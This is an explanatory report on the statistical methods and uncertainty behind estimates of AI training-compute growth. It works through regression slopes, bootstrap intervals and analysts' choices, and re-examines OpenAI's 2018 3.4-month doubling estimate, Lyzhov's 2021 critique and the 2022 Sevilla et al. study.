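# Statistical choices and uncertainty in estimates of how fast AI training compute grows

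## How a growth rate is estimated from a list of models

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in the final training run of an AI model. During training, a computer feeds examples through the model and adjusts its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, in many small steps. Nearly all of the operations are additions and multiplications, and they are usually counted in FLOP, or floating-point operations. The FLOP/s on chip data sheets is a speed, the number of these operations per second. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a public database of AI models, puts the training compute of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, at 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Its figure for GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI published in 2020, is 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, about 660,000 times as much.

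Researchers track training compute because larger training runs have tended to produce better models. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that about two-thirds of the improvement in language models over the previous decade came from increases in scale. Progress also depends on data and algorithms, but *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) points out that compute is the easiest of the three to quantify.

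Published growth rates differ widely. Sevilla and colleagues list two earlier estimates, a doubling every 3.4 months for 2012 to 2018 and a doubling in more than two years for 2018 to 2020. Over five years, doubling every 3.4 months multiplies compute by about 200,000, while doubling every two years multiplies it by less than six (own calculation). Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard dated 5 November 2026, gives a current figure of 5x a year for frontier language models since 2020, or a doubling every 5.2 months. To produce most such figures, researchers collect a list of models, fit a line to it and convert its slope to a growth rate.

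### What one data point is

The calculation uses a date and a compute estimate for each model. The date in Epoch AI's database is the day of publication, announcement or release. If the sources give only a month, Epoch AI enters the 15th, and if they give only a year, it enters 1 July. An error of two weeks hardly matters, but if compute grows 5x a year, an error of six months puts a model off the trend by a factor of 2.2 (own calculation).

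The compute estimate takes more work, because many developers do not publish one. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, part of the database's documentation, describes two main methods. One uses hardware details, multiplying the number of chips by the training time, the chip's peak speed, and the share of that speed the run achieved (its utilisation), which is typically 30–50% in large runs. OpenAI reported that training iGPT-L, one version of its image model ImageGPT, took about 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia V100s. With a peak speed of 125 × 10¹² FLOP/s per chip and an assumed utilisation of 30%, that comes to 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

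The other method counts operations from the design of the model. Passing one example through a network takes about two FLOP per connection, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the parameters, takes about twice as many FLOP as this forward pass. As a rule of thumb, the compute used to train a standard language model is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (words or word fragments) in the training text, multiplied by the number of passes over that text.

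Llama 2-70B, a language model from Meta, is documented well enough to estimate its training compute by both methods. The hardware method gives 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP and the counting method 8.4 × 10²³, a difference of 9%. Few recent models allow such a check. For GPT-4, Epoch AI had to work from secondhand reports of the hardware and the training time, and it sometimes infers a model's compute from its scores on standard tests. It therefore gives each record a confidence label. At 90% confidence, a "confident" figure is within a factor of 3 of the true value, a "likely" one within a factor of 10, and a "speculative" one within a factor of 31.

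The calculation excludes models with no estimate of training compute. Of the 3,731 models in the version of the database that Epoch AI documents, 1,429 have a figure for it. Developers often train a model several times to find good settings, but Sevilla and colleagues counted only the final run because papers often don't report the others.

Models built on other models are a separate problem, because Epoch AI includes the base model's compute in their totals. U-PaLM and Flan-PaLM, both built on Google's language model PaLM, are each listed at 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the same figure as PaLM itself. Most of the compute in these three data points therefore comes from one very large training run.

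### From exponential growth to a straight line

A quantity grows exponentially when it is multiplied by the same factor in each equal period of time. If compute starts at 1 unit and grows 5x a year, it reaches 5, 25 and 125 units after one, two and three years. On an ordinary graph, this curve is almost flat at first and then rises steeply. The base-10 logarithms of the same values are 0, 0.7, 1.4 and 2.1, which lie on a straight line because they rise by the same amount each year. A rise of 1 on this scale is a factor of ten, or one order of magnitude (OOM), so growth of 5x a year is 0.7 OOM a year.

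Using logarithms also keeps the largest models from dominating the fit. PaLM took about five million times as much compute as AlexNet, so on an ordinary scale AlexNet's compute would have almost no effect on the slope of a line through the two.

Real models scatter widely around any trend. In November 2022, to take one month from Epoch AI's list, OpenAI released GPT-3.5, at an estimated 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and DeepMind published a small language model called Mogrifier RLSTM, at 1.4 × 10¹⁷. The regression equation therefore has an error term:

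log₁₀(C) = a + b·t + error

Here C is training compute in FLOP, t is the publication date in years, a sets the height of the line and b is its slope in OOM a year. The error is the vertical distance of a model from the line. Least squares, the standard fitting method, picks the a and b that make the sum of the squared errors as small as possible. With y for log₁₀(C), and bars for averages over all the models, the slope is

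b = Σ(t − t̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ(t − t̄)²

Equivalently, the fitted slope is a weighted average of the slopes of the lines that join each model to the centre of the cloud of points, which is at the average date and average log compute. Each line is weighted by the square of the model's distance in time from the average date, so the estimate depends heavily on models near the two ends of the period and very little on those in the middle.

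The slope converts directly into the two units that most publications use:

growth rate per year = 10^b

doubling time in months = 12 · log₁₀(2) / b = 3.61 / b

| Growth rate | Slope b, in OOM a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 2x a year | 0.30 | 12 months |
| 4x a year | 0.60 | 6.0 months |
| 5x a year | 0.70 | 5.2 months |
| 10x a year | 1.00 | 3.6 months |

Sevilla and colleagues report a slope of 0.3 OOM a year alongside doubling times of both 10.7 and 11.6 months, because slopes of 0.34 and 0.31 both round to 0.3. Recomputing the doubling time from the rounded slope gives 12 months, so using the published doubling time is safer.

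### A worked example with six systems

The table below applies the formula to six systems, with dates and compute from Epoch AI's list. AlexNet and VGG16 classify images, GNMT is a translation system from Google, and the other three are language models from Nvidia, OpenAI and Google. These six were hand-picked to illustrate the arithmetic, so they cannot be used to estimate the trend of the field. The last three columns are this report's own calculations.

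| System | Date | Training compute (FLOP) | log₁₀ of compute | Distance from the line (OOM) | Weight in the slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 30 Sep 2012 | 4.7 × 10¹⁷ | 17.67 | −0.32 | 38% |
| VGG16 | 4 Sep 2014 | 1.2 × 10¹⁹ | 19.08 | −0.25 | 14% |
| GNMT | 26 Sep 2016 | 6.6 × 10²¹ | 21.82 | +1.06 | 2% |
| Megatron-BERT | 17 Sep 2019 | 2.2 × 10²² | 22.34 | −0.48 | 6% |
| GPT-3 | 28 May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 23.49 | +0.19 | 11% |
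| PaLM | 4 Apr 2022 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 24.40 | −0.19 | 30% |

The average date falls in early October 2017 and the average log compute is 21.47. The numerator of the slope formula sums to 46.3 and the denominator to 66.7, so b is 0.69. This means compute grows 4.9x a year, or doubles every 5.2 months.

Without AlexNet and VGG16, the same calculation gives b = 0.47, which is 2.9x a year and a doubling every 7.7 months. The four remaining compute figures are the same as before, but GNMT's position in the window has changed. GNMT used about eleven times as much compute as the six-system line predicts for its date, but it was near the middle of the original period, where its weight was only 2%. When the window starts in 2016, GNMT is the earliest point and carries 59% of the weight, so its high compute flattens the line.

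### The standard error of the slope

Another draw of models from the same underlying trend would have given a somewhat different slope. The standard error measures the typical size of that difference. Lecture notes on regression from Carnegie Mellon University (2015) give the variance of the slope, and its square root is the standard error:

standard error of b = σ / (√n · spread of dates)

In this formula, σ is the typical distance (in OOM) of models from the line, n is the number of models, and the spread is the standard deviation (in years) of their dates. The formula assumes that the errors are independent and about equally large at all dates. Analysts estimate σ from the sampled models' distances from the line.

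For the six systems, the estimate of σ is 0.63 OOM and the spread of dates is 3.3 years, which gives a standard error of 0.077 OOM a year (own calculation, as are the intervals that follow). With only six points, a 95% confidence interval, the range of trend values compatible with the data under the chosen method, extends 2.78 standard errors to each side of the estimate. It runs from 3.0x to 8.1x a year, or doubling times from 7.5 down to 4.0 months. For the last four systems alone, the interval runs from 0.8x a year, which would mean compute was shrinking, to 11x, a doubling every 3.5 months. Given these intervals, the two slopes are compatible despite the apparent difference in growth rate.

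The length of the window affects the standard error through both the number of models and the spread of their dates. Suppose that models appear at a constant rate and that their scatter around the trend stays the same over time. Halving the window then halves the number of models, which raises the standard error by a factor of √2, and halves the spread of their dates, which doubles it. Together, these effects raise the standard error by a factor of about 2.8. Cutting the window to a quarter raises it by a factor of 8. To restore the original precision with the half-length window, an analyst would need eight times as many models as it contains.

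A large sample can give a precise estimate of the slope even when individual models lie far from the line. Epoch AI fitted a line to 428 notable models published since 2010, where a model qualifies as notable through citations, state-of-the-art results, historical importance or wide use. R², the share of the variation in log compute associated with the date, was only 0.60. The results table gives growth of 4.7x a year, or a doubling every 5.4 months, with a 90% interval from 4.3x to 5.2x that Epoch AI computed from the standard error. Checking this interval using R² and the number of models gives 4.2x to 5.2x (own calculation), which agrees about as closely as the rounding allows. The headline figure on the same page is 4.4x a year, or a doubling every 5.6 months, which falls inside the interval.

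### The basic bootstrap

Most published intervals for compute growth come from the bootstrap, which replaces the formula with repeated refitting. Its premise is that the sample resembles the population it came from, so that drawing new samples from the sample imitates drawing new samples from the population. Hesterberg (2014), in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, describes the procedure for an average. For a growth rate it goes as follows:

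1. Start with the list of n models, and keep each model's date and compute together as a pair.
2. Draw n models from the list at random, putting each one back before the next draw. Some models will come up twice or more, and others not at all.
3. Fit the line to this resample and record its slope.
4. Repeat the draw and the fit many times, usually 1,000 or 10,000.
5. Sort the slopes and cut off the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. The remaining range is the 95% interval. For a 90% interval, cut off 5% at each end.

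Sevilla and colleagues used 1,000 bootstrap resamples. In each one, they also multiplied each compute estimate by a random factor between ½ and 2, because two ways of estimating the same model's compute had differed by about that much. Epoch AI's 2024 analysis also reported the slope of a log-linear fit with bootstrap intervals, and its comparisons of different curves also used 1,000 resamples.

The bootstrap works for almost any statistic, including ones without a convenient formula, such as the date at which a trend changes slope. But Hesterberg warns that the percentile interval from step 5 is too narrow in small samples. In one example, ten measurements of advertising time on television have an average of 9.21 minutes per half hour and a percentile interval from 8.38 to 9.99. The textbook interval for the same data runs from 8.21 to 10.20 (own calculation), so the percentile interval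 is about a fifth narrower. Several published trends in training compute are based on fewer than twenty models.

Doubling times are calculated by dividing by the slope, which makes their intervals hard to interpret when the slope could be close to zero. For 13 game-playing systems, Sevilla and colleagues report a doubling time of 4.5 months with an interval from −4.1 to 35.5 months. The lower bound is negative because some resamples slope downwards. As a positive slope approaches zero, the doubling time goes to infinity, and when the slope is negative, so is the doubling time. In such cases the interval for the slope, here 0.0 to 1.1 OOM a year, is more useful.

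### The choices an analyst has to make

Estimating a growth rate takes judgement in choosing the data points, the curve to fit and the interval. Once the points and curve are chosen, the formulas leave little room for judgement. One full set of choices is called a specification. Two options for each of the six choices below would make 64 specifications, and an ordinary confidence interval describes the uncertainty within only one of them.

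- What to count as training compute. The final run is the usual answer, but an analyst must also decide whether to add fine-tuning and the compute of a base model, and whether a descendant of an earlier model is a data point of its own.
- Which models to include. The list may hold all notable models, only language models, or only those of one company. It may also hold only frontier models, which Epoch AI defines on its database page as the ten largest by training compute at the time of release. In the documentation of the same database the number is five.
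- When the window begins and ends. In the six-system example, moving the start from 2012 to 2016 lengthened the doubling time by half.
- What to do with outliers. Sevilla and colleagues dropped models that lay more than two standard deviations below the average log compute of models published within a year and a half of them. They kept unusually large models by default, since those were the ones pushing the limits of the field.
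- Which curve to fit. A single straight line assumes one growth rate for the whole period. The alternatives let the trend bend or jump at a breakpoint, and analysts often compare them by a score such as the Bayesian Information Criterion (BIC), which rewards fit and penalises extra parameters.
- How to compute the interval. The standard-error formula and the bootstrap can differ, and so can bootstraps with and without random errors in the compute estimates. The confidence level matters as well: Epoch AI mostly reports 90% intervals and the 2022 study 95% ones, which in a large sample are about 19% wider on the log scale for the same data (own calculation).

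## Two early estimates: 3.4 months in 2018 and more than two years in 2021

In May 2018 two researchers at OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, estimated that the compute of the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown 11.5x a year. Almost three years later Alex Lyzhov found that the compute of the largest run had less than doubled since their estimate. These very different results both depend heavily on AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind published in October 2017. It falls near the end of the first period and is the record from which the second starts.

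### Fifteen results and one line

The chart in OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) contains 15 results, the latest being AlphaZero, a board-game program from December 2017. Amodei and Hernandez chose results that were relatively well known, used a lot of compute for their time and came with enough information for an estimate. They set no numerical thresholds. The compute condition left enough room for judgement to include DQN, DeepMind's Atari-playing program from December 2013, which by OpenAI's count used about 200 times less compute than AlexNet had fifteen months earlier.

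Amodei and Hernandez counted operations for most of the results and used the hardware method for the rest, usually assuming a utilisation of a third. In most cases they also checked with the people who had trained the model, and they aimed to be right within a factor of 2 to 3. The two methods' estimates for AlexNet differ by 7%. Google's translation system GNMT required more guesswork. Its production version used 100 to 1,000 times as much data as the version with known training time, but went through it once instead of ten times. That implies 10 to 100 times as much compute, so they used the geometric mean, about 32.

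OpenAI's post originally gave the doubling time as 3.5 months. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018), which came out a day later, quotes that version, with 3.5 months in the opening sentence and 3.43 months in the chart caption. OpenAI's current text has 3.4 in both places, so the correction seems to concern the rounding rather than the fit. The rounding still matters for extrapolation. Over five years, compute grows by a factor of 200,000 with a doubling time of 3.4 months, but by 145,000 with 3.5 months. Garfinkel's *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"* rounds the same estimate to three months, which gives a factor of more than a million (own calculations).

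Amodei and Hernandez published no interval for their doubling time. Two of their 15 results are enough to nearly reproduce the estimate. AlphaGo Zero used about 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet, or 18.2 doublings, and appeared 61 months later, which gives 3.35 months per doubling. If both compute estimates were wrong by a factor of 3, in opposite directions, the result would still lie between 2.9 and 4.1 months (own calculations). Errors in the compute figures therefore matter fairly little, and less than the choice of results.

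The missing interval can be estimated roughly. OpenAI shows its calculations for eleven of the 15 results, and a later commentary gives AlphaGo Zero's total as 1,860 petaflop/s-days (1.6 × 10²³ FLOP). A line fitted to these twelve values, with each system dated by its first publication, has a doubling time of 3.3 months and a 95% interval from 2.3 to 5.4 months (own calculation, as are the variations that follow). DQN's compute is less than 1/300 of the line's value at that date. Without DQN, the doubling time is 3.6 months.

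OpenAI also listed six important results that had used little compute, and left them out of the fit. One was *Attention Is All You Need*, the June 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the network design behind modern language models. Its model took less compute to train than the image classifier ResNet had eighteen months earlier. Adding it to the twelve values lengthens the doubling time from 3.3 to 3.8 months. Adding all six, with OpenAI's upper bounds standing in for exact values, brings the doubling time back to 3.3 months, because the other five date from 2013 and 2014 and lower the early part of the fitted line. Choosing large models makes growth look fast only when the choice is stricter in later years than in earlier ones.

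The straight line also runs through a period of very uneven growth, so the doubling time of 3.4 months is an average over a slower stretch and a faster one. According to OpenAI, most results until 2014 used one to eight GPUs, the graphics chips on which researchers train neural networks. From 2014 to 2016, large-scale results used 10 to 100, and diminishing returns from splitting the work across more chips limited the value of larger runs. From 2016, new training methods and specialised chips raised that limit. Compute doubled every 6.6 months from AlexNet to Deep Speech 2, Baidu's speech recogniser of December 2015, and every 1.8 months from Deep Speech 2 to AlphaGo Zero (own calculation).

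### A second era, back to 1959

In November 2019 Girish Sastry and three colleagues at OpenAI added about ten older results to the chart, starting with the perceptron, an early neural network, in 1959. Papers from those decades often omit hardware details, so the team aimed only for the right order of magnitude. They found a doubling time of about two years (1.4x a year) up to 2012, close to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. From about 2012 the doubling time was 3.4 months, as before.

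OpenAI wrote that it could "clearly see" the two eras in the data, but described no test of other break dates. The original chart also starts in 2012, so the break falls where the old sample meets the new one. OpenAI started the chart there because few researchers used GPUs for machine learning before 2012. That reason is based on the history of hardware and doesn't establish what range of break dates the data would allow.

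Training compute almost certainly began to grow faster. If it had kept doubling every two years, it would have grown about sixfold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero (own calculation) instead of 300,000-fold. It is much less clear when the acceleration began. Sevilla and colleagues, using a larger sample, saw no jump between the two eras, and their estimated growth rates barely changed when they moved the boundary from 2012 to 2010. They preferred 2010, partly because researchers were already training large networks on GPUs by then.

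### What the first readers made of 3.4 months

The first published replies accepted the growth rate and debated its consequences. In *Interpreting AI compute trends*, Carey (2018) asked how long anyone could pay for it. Carey estimated that AlphaGo Zero had cost about $10 million. Compute was growing tenfold every year while the price of a unit of compute fell tenfold only every 4 to 12 years, so the cost of the largest experiment would rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. At that pace, a single experiment would cost $200 billion, or 1% of US GDP, within five to six years, and a company able to spend $20 billion would have to stop after about four. Allowing for much cheaper specialised chips, Carey concluded that the trend could last at most another 3.5 to 10 years. Lohn and Musser, writing in 2022 for CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, also judged the rate unsustainable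 and thought a slowdown might have begun.

Garfinkel objected to how people used the number. OpenAI had presented the trend as a reason to prepare for systems far more capable than those of the time. Garfinkel pointed out that the same data could justify the opposite conclusion. If compute had grown faster than people realised, each doubling had produced less progress than they thought, and the growth would hit its limits sooner. He added that the data described only the best-funded projects, so someone who thinks progress depends on the compute available to a typical talented researcher would learn little from it.

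Both arguments are about what happens if the trend continues, and for some time nobody had checked whether it did. In March 2019 another blogger's post, *On AI and Compute*, still used AlphaGo Zero as the latest data point and assumed, for lack of good data, that growth had continued at about the same rate.

### A record that hardly moved

Lyzhov (2021), in *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, estimated the compute of several large experiments published after OpenAI's post, including Google's chatbot Meena and DeepMind's StarCraft II program AlphaStar, and plotted them on OpenAI's chart together with GPT-3. The compute of the largest run grew by less than one doubling from 2018 to 2021, compared with around ten doublings from 2015 to 2018. A training run on OpenAI's trend line in 2021 would have used roughly 100 times the compute of GPT-3 and, by Lyzhov's estimate,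 cost $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion.

Sevilla and colleagues summarised this finding as a doubling time of more than two years. A more exact figure is hard to give. They report that GPT-3 took 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, which means a doubling every 54 months, given the 31 months between the two. With OpenAI's figure for AlphaGo Zero and Epoch AI's for GPT-3, the ratio is 1.9 and the doubling time is 33 months (own calculations). When growth is this small, a modest change in either estimate moves the doubling time by years. Researchers later revised the figure for AlphaGo Zero.

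A growth rate calculated from two records depends entirely on those two models, so an unusual one affects it more than it would affect a regression over many models. AlphaGo Zero used about 12 times as much compute as the line through the twelve OpenAI values predicts for its date (own calculation). It made OpenAI's trend steeper because it came at the end of the window, and it made Lyzhov's trend flatter because it was the starting point of the comparison.

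Another problem with records is that they cannot fall. Suppose that compute doubles every six months and one developer trains a model with ten times the compute of the trend. A model on the trend will take twenty months to catch up, and until then the record will not move, even though the trend has not changed (own calculation).

The estimate depends heavily on the starting record, even with Lyzhov's endpoint of GPT-3. From AlphaGo Zero to GPT-3, the doubling time is 33 months, using the second of the two ratios above. From GNMT (September 2016), the largest result of that year on OpenAI's chart, compute grew 47-fold in the 44 months to GPT-3, doubling every 7.9 months (own calculation). Moving the start back by thirteen months changes the result from near-stagnation to fairly rapid growth. That growth is still much slower than the 3.4-month trend, which would have produced thirteen doublings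 in those 44 months instead of five and a half.

Lyzhov's factor of 100, which is the gap between GPT-3 and OpenAI's fitted line, also depends on the starting point. If compute had doubled every 3.4 months starting from AlphaGo Zero itself, the largest run in April 2021 would have used about 2,700 times as much compute as GPT-3 (own calculation).

In the comments under the post, readers disputed Lyzhov's estimate of AlphaStar's training compute. Lyzhov had put it at 2 × 10²³ FLOP, about the same as AlphaGo Zero. One reader cited an older calculation of 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would have kept the trend roughly on track. That calculation assumed that each of 600 agents used 16 chips for 14 days. Lyzhov replied that the 600 were successive versions, which DeepMind had not trained side by side for the whole period, and used the figures of 12 agents and 44 days from DeepMind's later paper. Another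 reader then lowered the estimate to 6 × 10²² FLOP because Lyzhov had confused chips with the boards that carry them. The highest and lowest estimates differ by a factor of 40. Lyzhov's reading of the older calculation is more convincing, and with either of the lower figures AlphaStar sets no clear new record, so the post's conclusion still holds.

### The same window with twice as many models

Sevilla and colleagues had found a doubling time of 5.7 months (4.3x a year) for 2012 to 2022 and wanted to know why it was so much longer than OpenAI's. They had used a larger sample and a longer period, and had treated the most compute-heavy models as a separate group. To see which difference mattered, they fitted the trend in their own data over OpenAI's period (AlexNet to AlphaZero), the years after AlphaZero, and the whole period. In the table, "large-scale" models are those with exceptionally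 high compute for their date, and "regular-scale" models are the rest.

| Window | Models | Number | Doubling time in months (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sep 2012 to Dec 2017 | All | 31 | 3.7 (2.8 to 6.2) |
| Sep 2012 to Dec 2017 | Regular-scale | 24 | 4.5 (3.2 to 7.8) |
| Sep 2015 to Dec 2017 | Large-scale | 7 | 3.0 (2.1 to 3.5) |
| Dec 2017 to Feb 2022 | All | 62 | 4.5 (3.3 to 7.1) |
| Dec 2017 to Feb 2022 | Regular-scale | 47 | 4.2 (3.1 to 6.0) |
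| Dec 2017 to Feb 2022 | Large-scale | 15 | 8.7 (5.4 to 14.6) |
| Sep 2012 to Feb 2022 | All | 93 | 5.7 (4.9 to 6.8) |
| Sep 2012 to Feb 2022 | Regular-scale | 72 | 5.7 (5.0 to 6.8) |

Over OpenAI's window, the 31 models gave a doubling time of 3.7 months, close to the original 3.4. This sample had twice as many models, selected under different rules, so the small size of OpenAI's sample cannot explain its fast growth rate. However, the interval extends to 6.2 months and so includes the 5.7 months estimated for the full period. The data up to 2017 alone could not have excluded the slower rate.

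Sevilla and colleagues offer two interpretations of the table. There may have been a single trend, with training compute doubling about every four months until the end of 2017 and about every five months afterwards. Or there may have been two trends, with a group of very large models splitting off in late 2015, beginning with DeepMind's first AlphaGo, while the other models continued on the earlier trend. OpenAI's line would then be too steep because it starts among ordinary models and ends among very large ones.

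They favoured two trends partly because Lyzhov had shown that a single trend did not extend past 2017, and they thought a separate large-scale trend predicted the later models better. They also believed that the largest models resulted from a sharp change in funding. They collected rough cost estimates of $35 million for AlphaGo Zero, $12 million for AlphaStar and $4.6 million for GPT-3. From 2016, companies were willing to spend far more on one model than earlier trends would have suggested.

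Lyzhov's argument is weaker than it looks, because the single-trend reading already includes a slowdown after 2017. But that reading doesn't explain why growth slowed so much among the record-setting runs. If compute growth had slowed for all runs from a doubling every 3.7 months to one every 4.5 months, the compute used in the largest run should have doubled about seven times between AlphaGo Zero and GPT-3 (own calculation), but it grew by less than one doubling.

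The table shows another problem with a single trend, which Sevilla and colleagues do not discuss. The doubling time for the whole period, 5.7 months, is longer than the doubling time in either part. If growth had only slowed, the overall doubling time would lie between the earlier and later ones. The overall line can be flatter than the lines for both parts only if the second line starts below where the first ended, and the fitted values confirm that it does. The line for the first window ends at about 10²¹ FLOP in December 2017, and the line for the second begins at about 5 × 10¹⁹, twenty times lower.

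The 20-fold drop between the two windows is more likely to reflect a change in the mix of models than a sudden cut in the size of developers' training runs, with very large systems concentrated at the end of the first window and many ordinary ones at the start of the second. Excluding the large-scale models reduces the drop from a factor of 20 to a factor of 5 (own calculation). This favours the two-trend reading, though part of the drop remains unexplained.

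The slowdown also remains when the sample is split by scale, but only among the largest models, the ones that OpenAI and Lyzhov had set out to measure. The doubling time for large-scale models went from 3.0 to 8.7 months, and the intervals around those two estimates do not overlap. For regular-scale models it hardly changed, from 4.5 to 4.2 months. However, the 3.0-month estimate comes from just seven systems published within 27 months, and Sevilla and colleagues said that they were not confident in the distinction between regular-scale and large-scale models.

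## The 2022 study: choosing time windows and splitting the models into two groups

Sevilla and colleagues collected 123 systems from 1952 to 2022, about eight times as many as in OpenAI's original chart. A system qualified if it involved learning, came with experimental results and advanced the state of the art. It also needed some mark of importance, such as more than 1,000 citations or use in a notable product. Because papers from 2020 onwards had little time to be cited, the team used their own judgement for those years. They warn that models chosen this way tend to be large and recent. Too many large recent models would steepen the fitted line and shorten the estimated doubling time.

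The 2022 study divided its seventy years of data into periods and split the models from late 2015 onward into two groups by their compute. The table lists the main fits. "All" means every model except a few with unusually low compute.

| Window | Models | Number | Doubling time in months (95% CI) | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1952–2009 | All | 19 | 21.3 (16.2 to 31.3) | 0.77 |
| 1952–2011 | All | 26 | 19.6 (15.6 to 25.0) | 0.83 |
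| 2010–2022 | All | 98 | 5.6 (5.0 to 6.2) | 0.70 |
| 2010–2022 | Regular-scale | 77 | 5.6 (5.1 to 6.2) | 0.78 |
| 2012–2022 | All | 91 | 5.7 (4.9 to 6.7) | 0.58 |
| 2012–2022 | Regular-scale | 72 | 5.7 (4.9 to 6.7) | 0.69 |
| 2010–2016 | All | 20 | 5.3 (3.9 to 8.5) | 0.55 |
| 2016–2022 | All | 79 | 6.7 (4.9 to 10.0) | 0.33 |
| 2016–2022 | Regular-scale | 60 | 5.9 (4.4 to 7.9) | 0.48 |
| 2016–2022 | Large-scale | 19 | 10.7 (7.9 to 25.6) | 0.66 |

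### Moving the start from 2010 to 2012

Before 2010, training compute doubled about every 21 months (1.5x a year), which is close to Moore's law. This estimate uses only 19 models from 58 years, so its interval is wide and includes both 18 and 30 months. From 2010, the doubling time was 5.6 months (4.4x a year). The intervals for the two periods are so far apart that the acceleration is not in doubt.

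Starting in 2012 instead of 2010 changes the doubling time by only 0.1 months. The later start removes seven models, which had little effect on the slope because they lie close to the trend of the later models. Extended back to January 2010, the line fitted to the later window passes through about 1.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP (own calculation), close to the starting value of about 10¹⁵ FLOP for the line fitted with the seven models included. Models at the very beginning of a window can shift the slope more because each has a large weight, as GNMT did in the six-system example when it became the earliest point.

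Early points make the slope of the trend more certain even when they fit the trend. Removing them shrinks the sample by only 7% but makes the interval 50% wider.

The later window probably starts near the end of 2012, despite its label. Sevilla and colleagues count 91 models in it, fewer than the 93 in another fit that starts with AlexNet in September 2012. The start and end values they give for the line also imply that the window spans only about nine years (own calculation).

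The gap between the two trend lines at the boundary is better evidence of when growth accelerated than their slopes are. If the boundary is 2010, the old trend ends at 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP and the new one starts five times higher. If it is 2012, the old trend ends at 3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP and the new one starts at 10¹⁷, about thirty times higher (own calculations). A line fitted to a period of slow growth ends too low if that period also includes the first models of a faster trend, so the larger gap in 2012 suggests that growth had already sped up before then. This supports the choice of 2010, which Sevilla and colleagues justified with the history of the field.

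In a summary of the paper, Sevilla and colleagues write that training compute has grown by a factor of 10 billion since 2010, but their fitted line rises by a factor of only 60 million over the same years. The larger figure presumably comes from comparing a small early model with the largest recent ones. If it reflected the trend, compute would have doubled every 4.4 months (own calculations).

### Choosing the large-scale models

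Sevilla and colleagues first looked at the chart and marked the models that seemed to stand above the rest. Afterwards they looked for a rule that would pick out the same ones. The rule uses a Z-score, which compares a model with others published near the same date:

Z = (log compute of the model − average log compute of its neighbours) / standard deviation of the neighbours' log compute

From 2016, models with a Z-score of 0.76 or more count as large-scale. The only justification for this threshold is that it reproduces the choices made by eye. It is also unclear which models count as neighbours, because the paper's description of the method uses a window of 1.5 years around the publication date, while the table of definitions uses 2 years. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* also gives 2 years when it describes the old rule. The difference could change which group a model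 near the threshold belongs to.

The headline doubling times are 5.7 months for regular-scale models and 9.9 months (2.3x a year) for large-scale ones, with an interval of 7.7 to 17.1 months for the large-scale estimate. The 9.9-month estimate comes from a fit to 16 large-scale models. The fit in the table above includes 19 and gives 10.7 months, and one of the paper's charts marks 20 models as large-scale.

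For the regular-scale trend from 2010 to 2022, the better range to quote for the doubling time is 5.1 to 6.2 months, from the detailed results for the full period. The published summary gives 4.3 to 9.0 months, but that interval seems to come from a fit that stops around 2015. The line in the same row of the summary rises from 7 × 10¹⁴ to 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, which takes only five and a half years at the stated rate (own calculation).

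Epoch AI's later *Large-scale AI models* uses "large-scale" in a different sense, for any model trained with more than 10²³ FLOP, regardless of its date.

### What sorting by compute does to a slope

The regression predicts compute from date, so selecting models by their compute can change the slope. Suppose compute grows 5x a year, and each year brings three models, one on the trend, one ten times above it and one ten times below. In year 0, the three models use 10¹⁹, 10²⁰ and 10²¹ FLOP. An analyst who keeps only models of at least 10²¹ FLOP will have one model from year 0, one from year 1, two from year 2 and all three from year 3. A line fitted to these seven points grows only 2.1x a year, because the cutoff removes the lower models from the early years but not from the later ones.

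The Z-score rule avoids this problem because its cutoff rises with the trend. In the example, keeping the top model of each year gives exactly 5x a year. But this works only if the scatter around the trend stays the same. If the top model's lead over the trend shrank steadily from a factor of ten to about a factor of three over the three years, the top models would grow only 3.4x a year, even though the trend still grew 5x a year.

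Sorting also creates two groups that look separate, whether or not there were two to begin with. If the models from 2016 to 2022 formed one group with bell-shaped scatter around a single trend, about 22% of them would have a Z-score of at least 0.76. The actual share is 24% (19 of 79). In such a single group, the average model above the cutoff would be 1.7 standard deviations higher than the average model below it. If the models' dates are spread fairly evenly, the slope and R² for all models in those years imply a standard deviation of about 1.3 OOM, so the expected gap is about 2.2 OOM. In the published fits, the large-scale line is above the regular-scale line by 3.1 OOM at the start and 1.5 OOM at the end, or 2.3 OOM on average (own calculations).

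The size of the large-scale group and its distance from the other models are therefore no evidence for a second trend. They don't rule one out, since a real second group could have the same size and distance.

The difference in slopes is harder to explain by sorting alone. Splitting a single group with constant scatter would give two parallel lines, but the published lines converge, with doubling times of 10.7 and 5.9 months. The intervals for these estimates just touch at 7.9 months. Sevilla and colleagues thought the slower growth of the large-scale models might be noise.

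Part of it may also come from the Z-scores at the end of the dataset. A model published in early 2022 can only be compared with older models. If the window is 1.5 years, those models are on average about nine months older, and at 4.3x a year compute triples in that time. The newer model's Z-score is therefore about 0.4 too high, which is half the threshold (own calculation). As a result, the large-scale group can include models in the last months that are smaller relative to their contemporaries than in earlier years, which flattens its trend line.

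Sevilla and colleagues checked the threshold by lowering it from 0.76 to 0.60 and 0.54, which changed the doubling time of the large-scale models from 10.3 months to 10.7 and 11.6. (The 10.3 is a third figure for the original threshold, after 9.9 and 10.7.) The slope therefore doesn't depend on the exact cutoff. But it could be just as stable if the large-scale models were only the top of a single continuous distribution, so this test can't settle whether there are two trends. A more direct check would be whether few models have Z-scores near 0.76 and many lie on either side. Without such a dip, the threshold would be dividing a continuous range.

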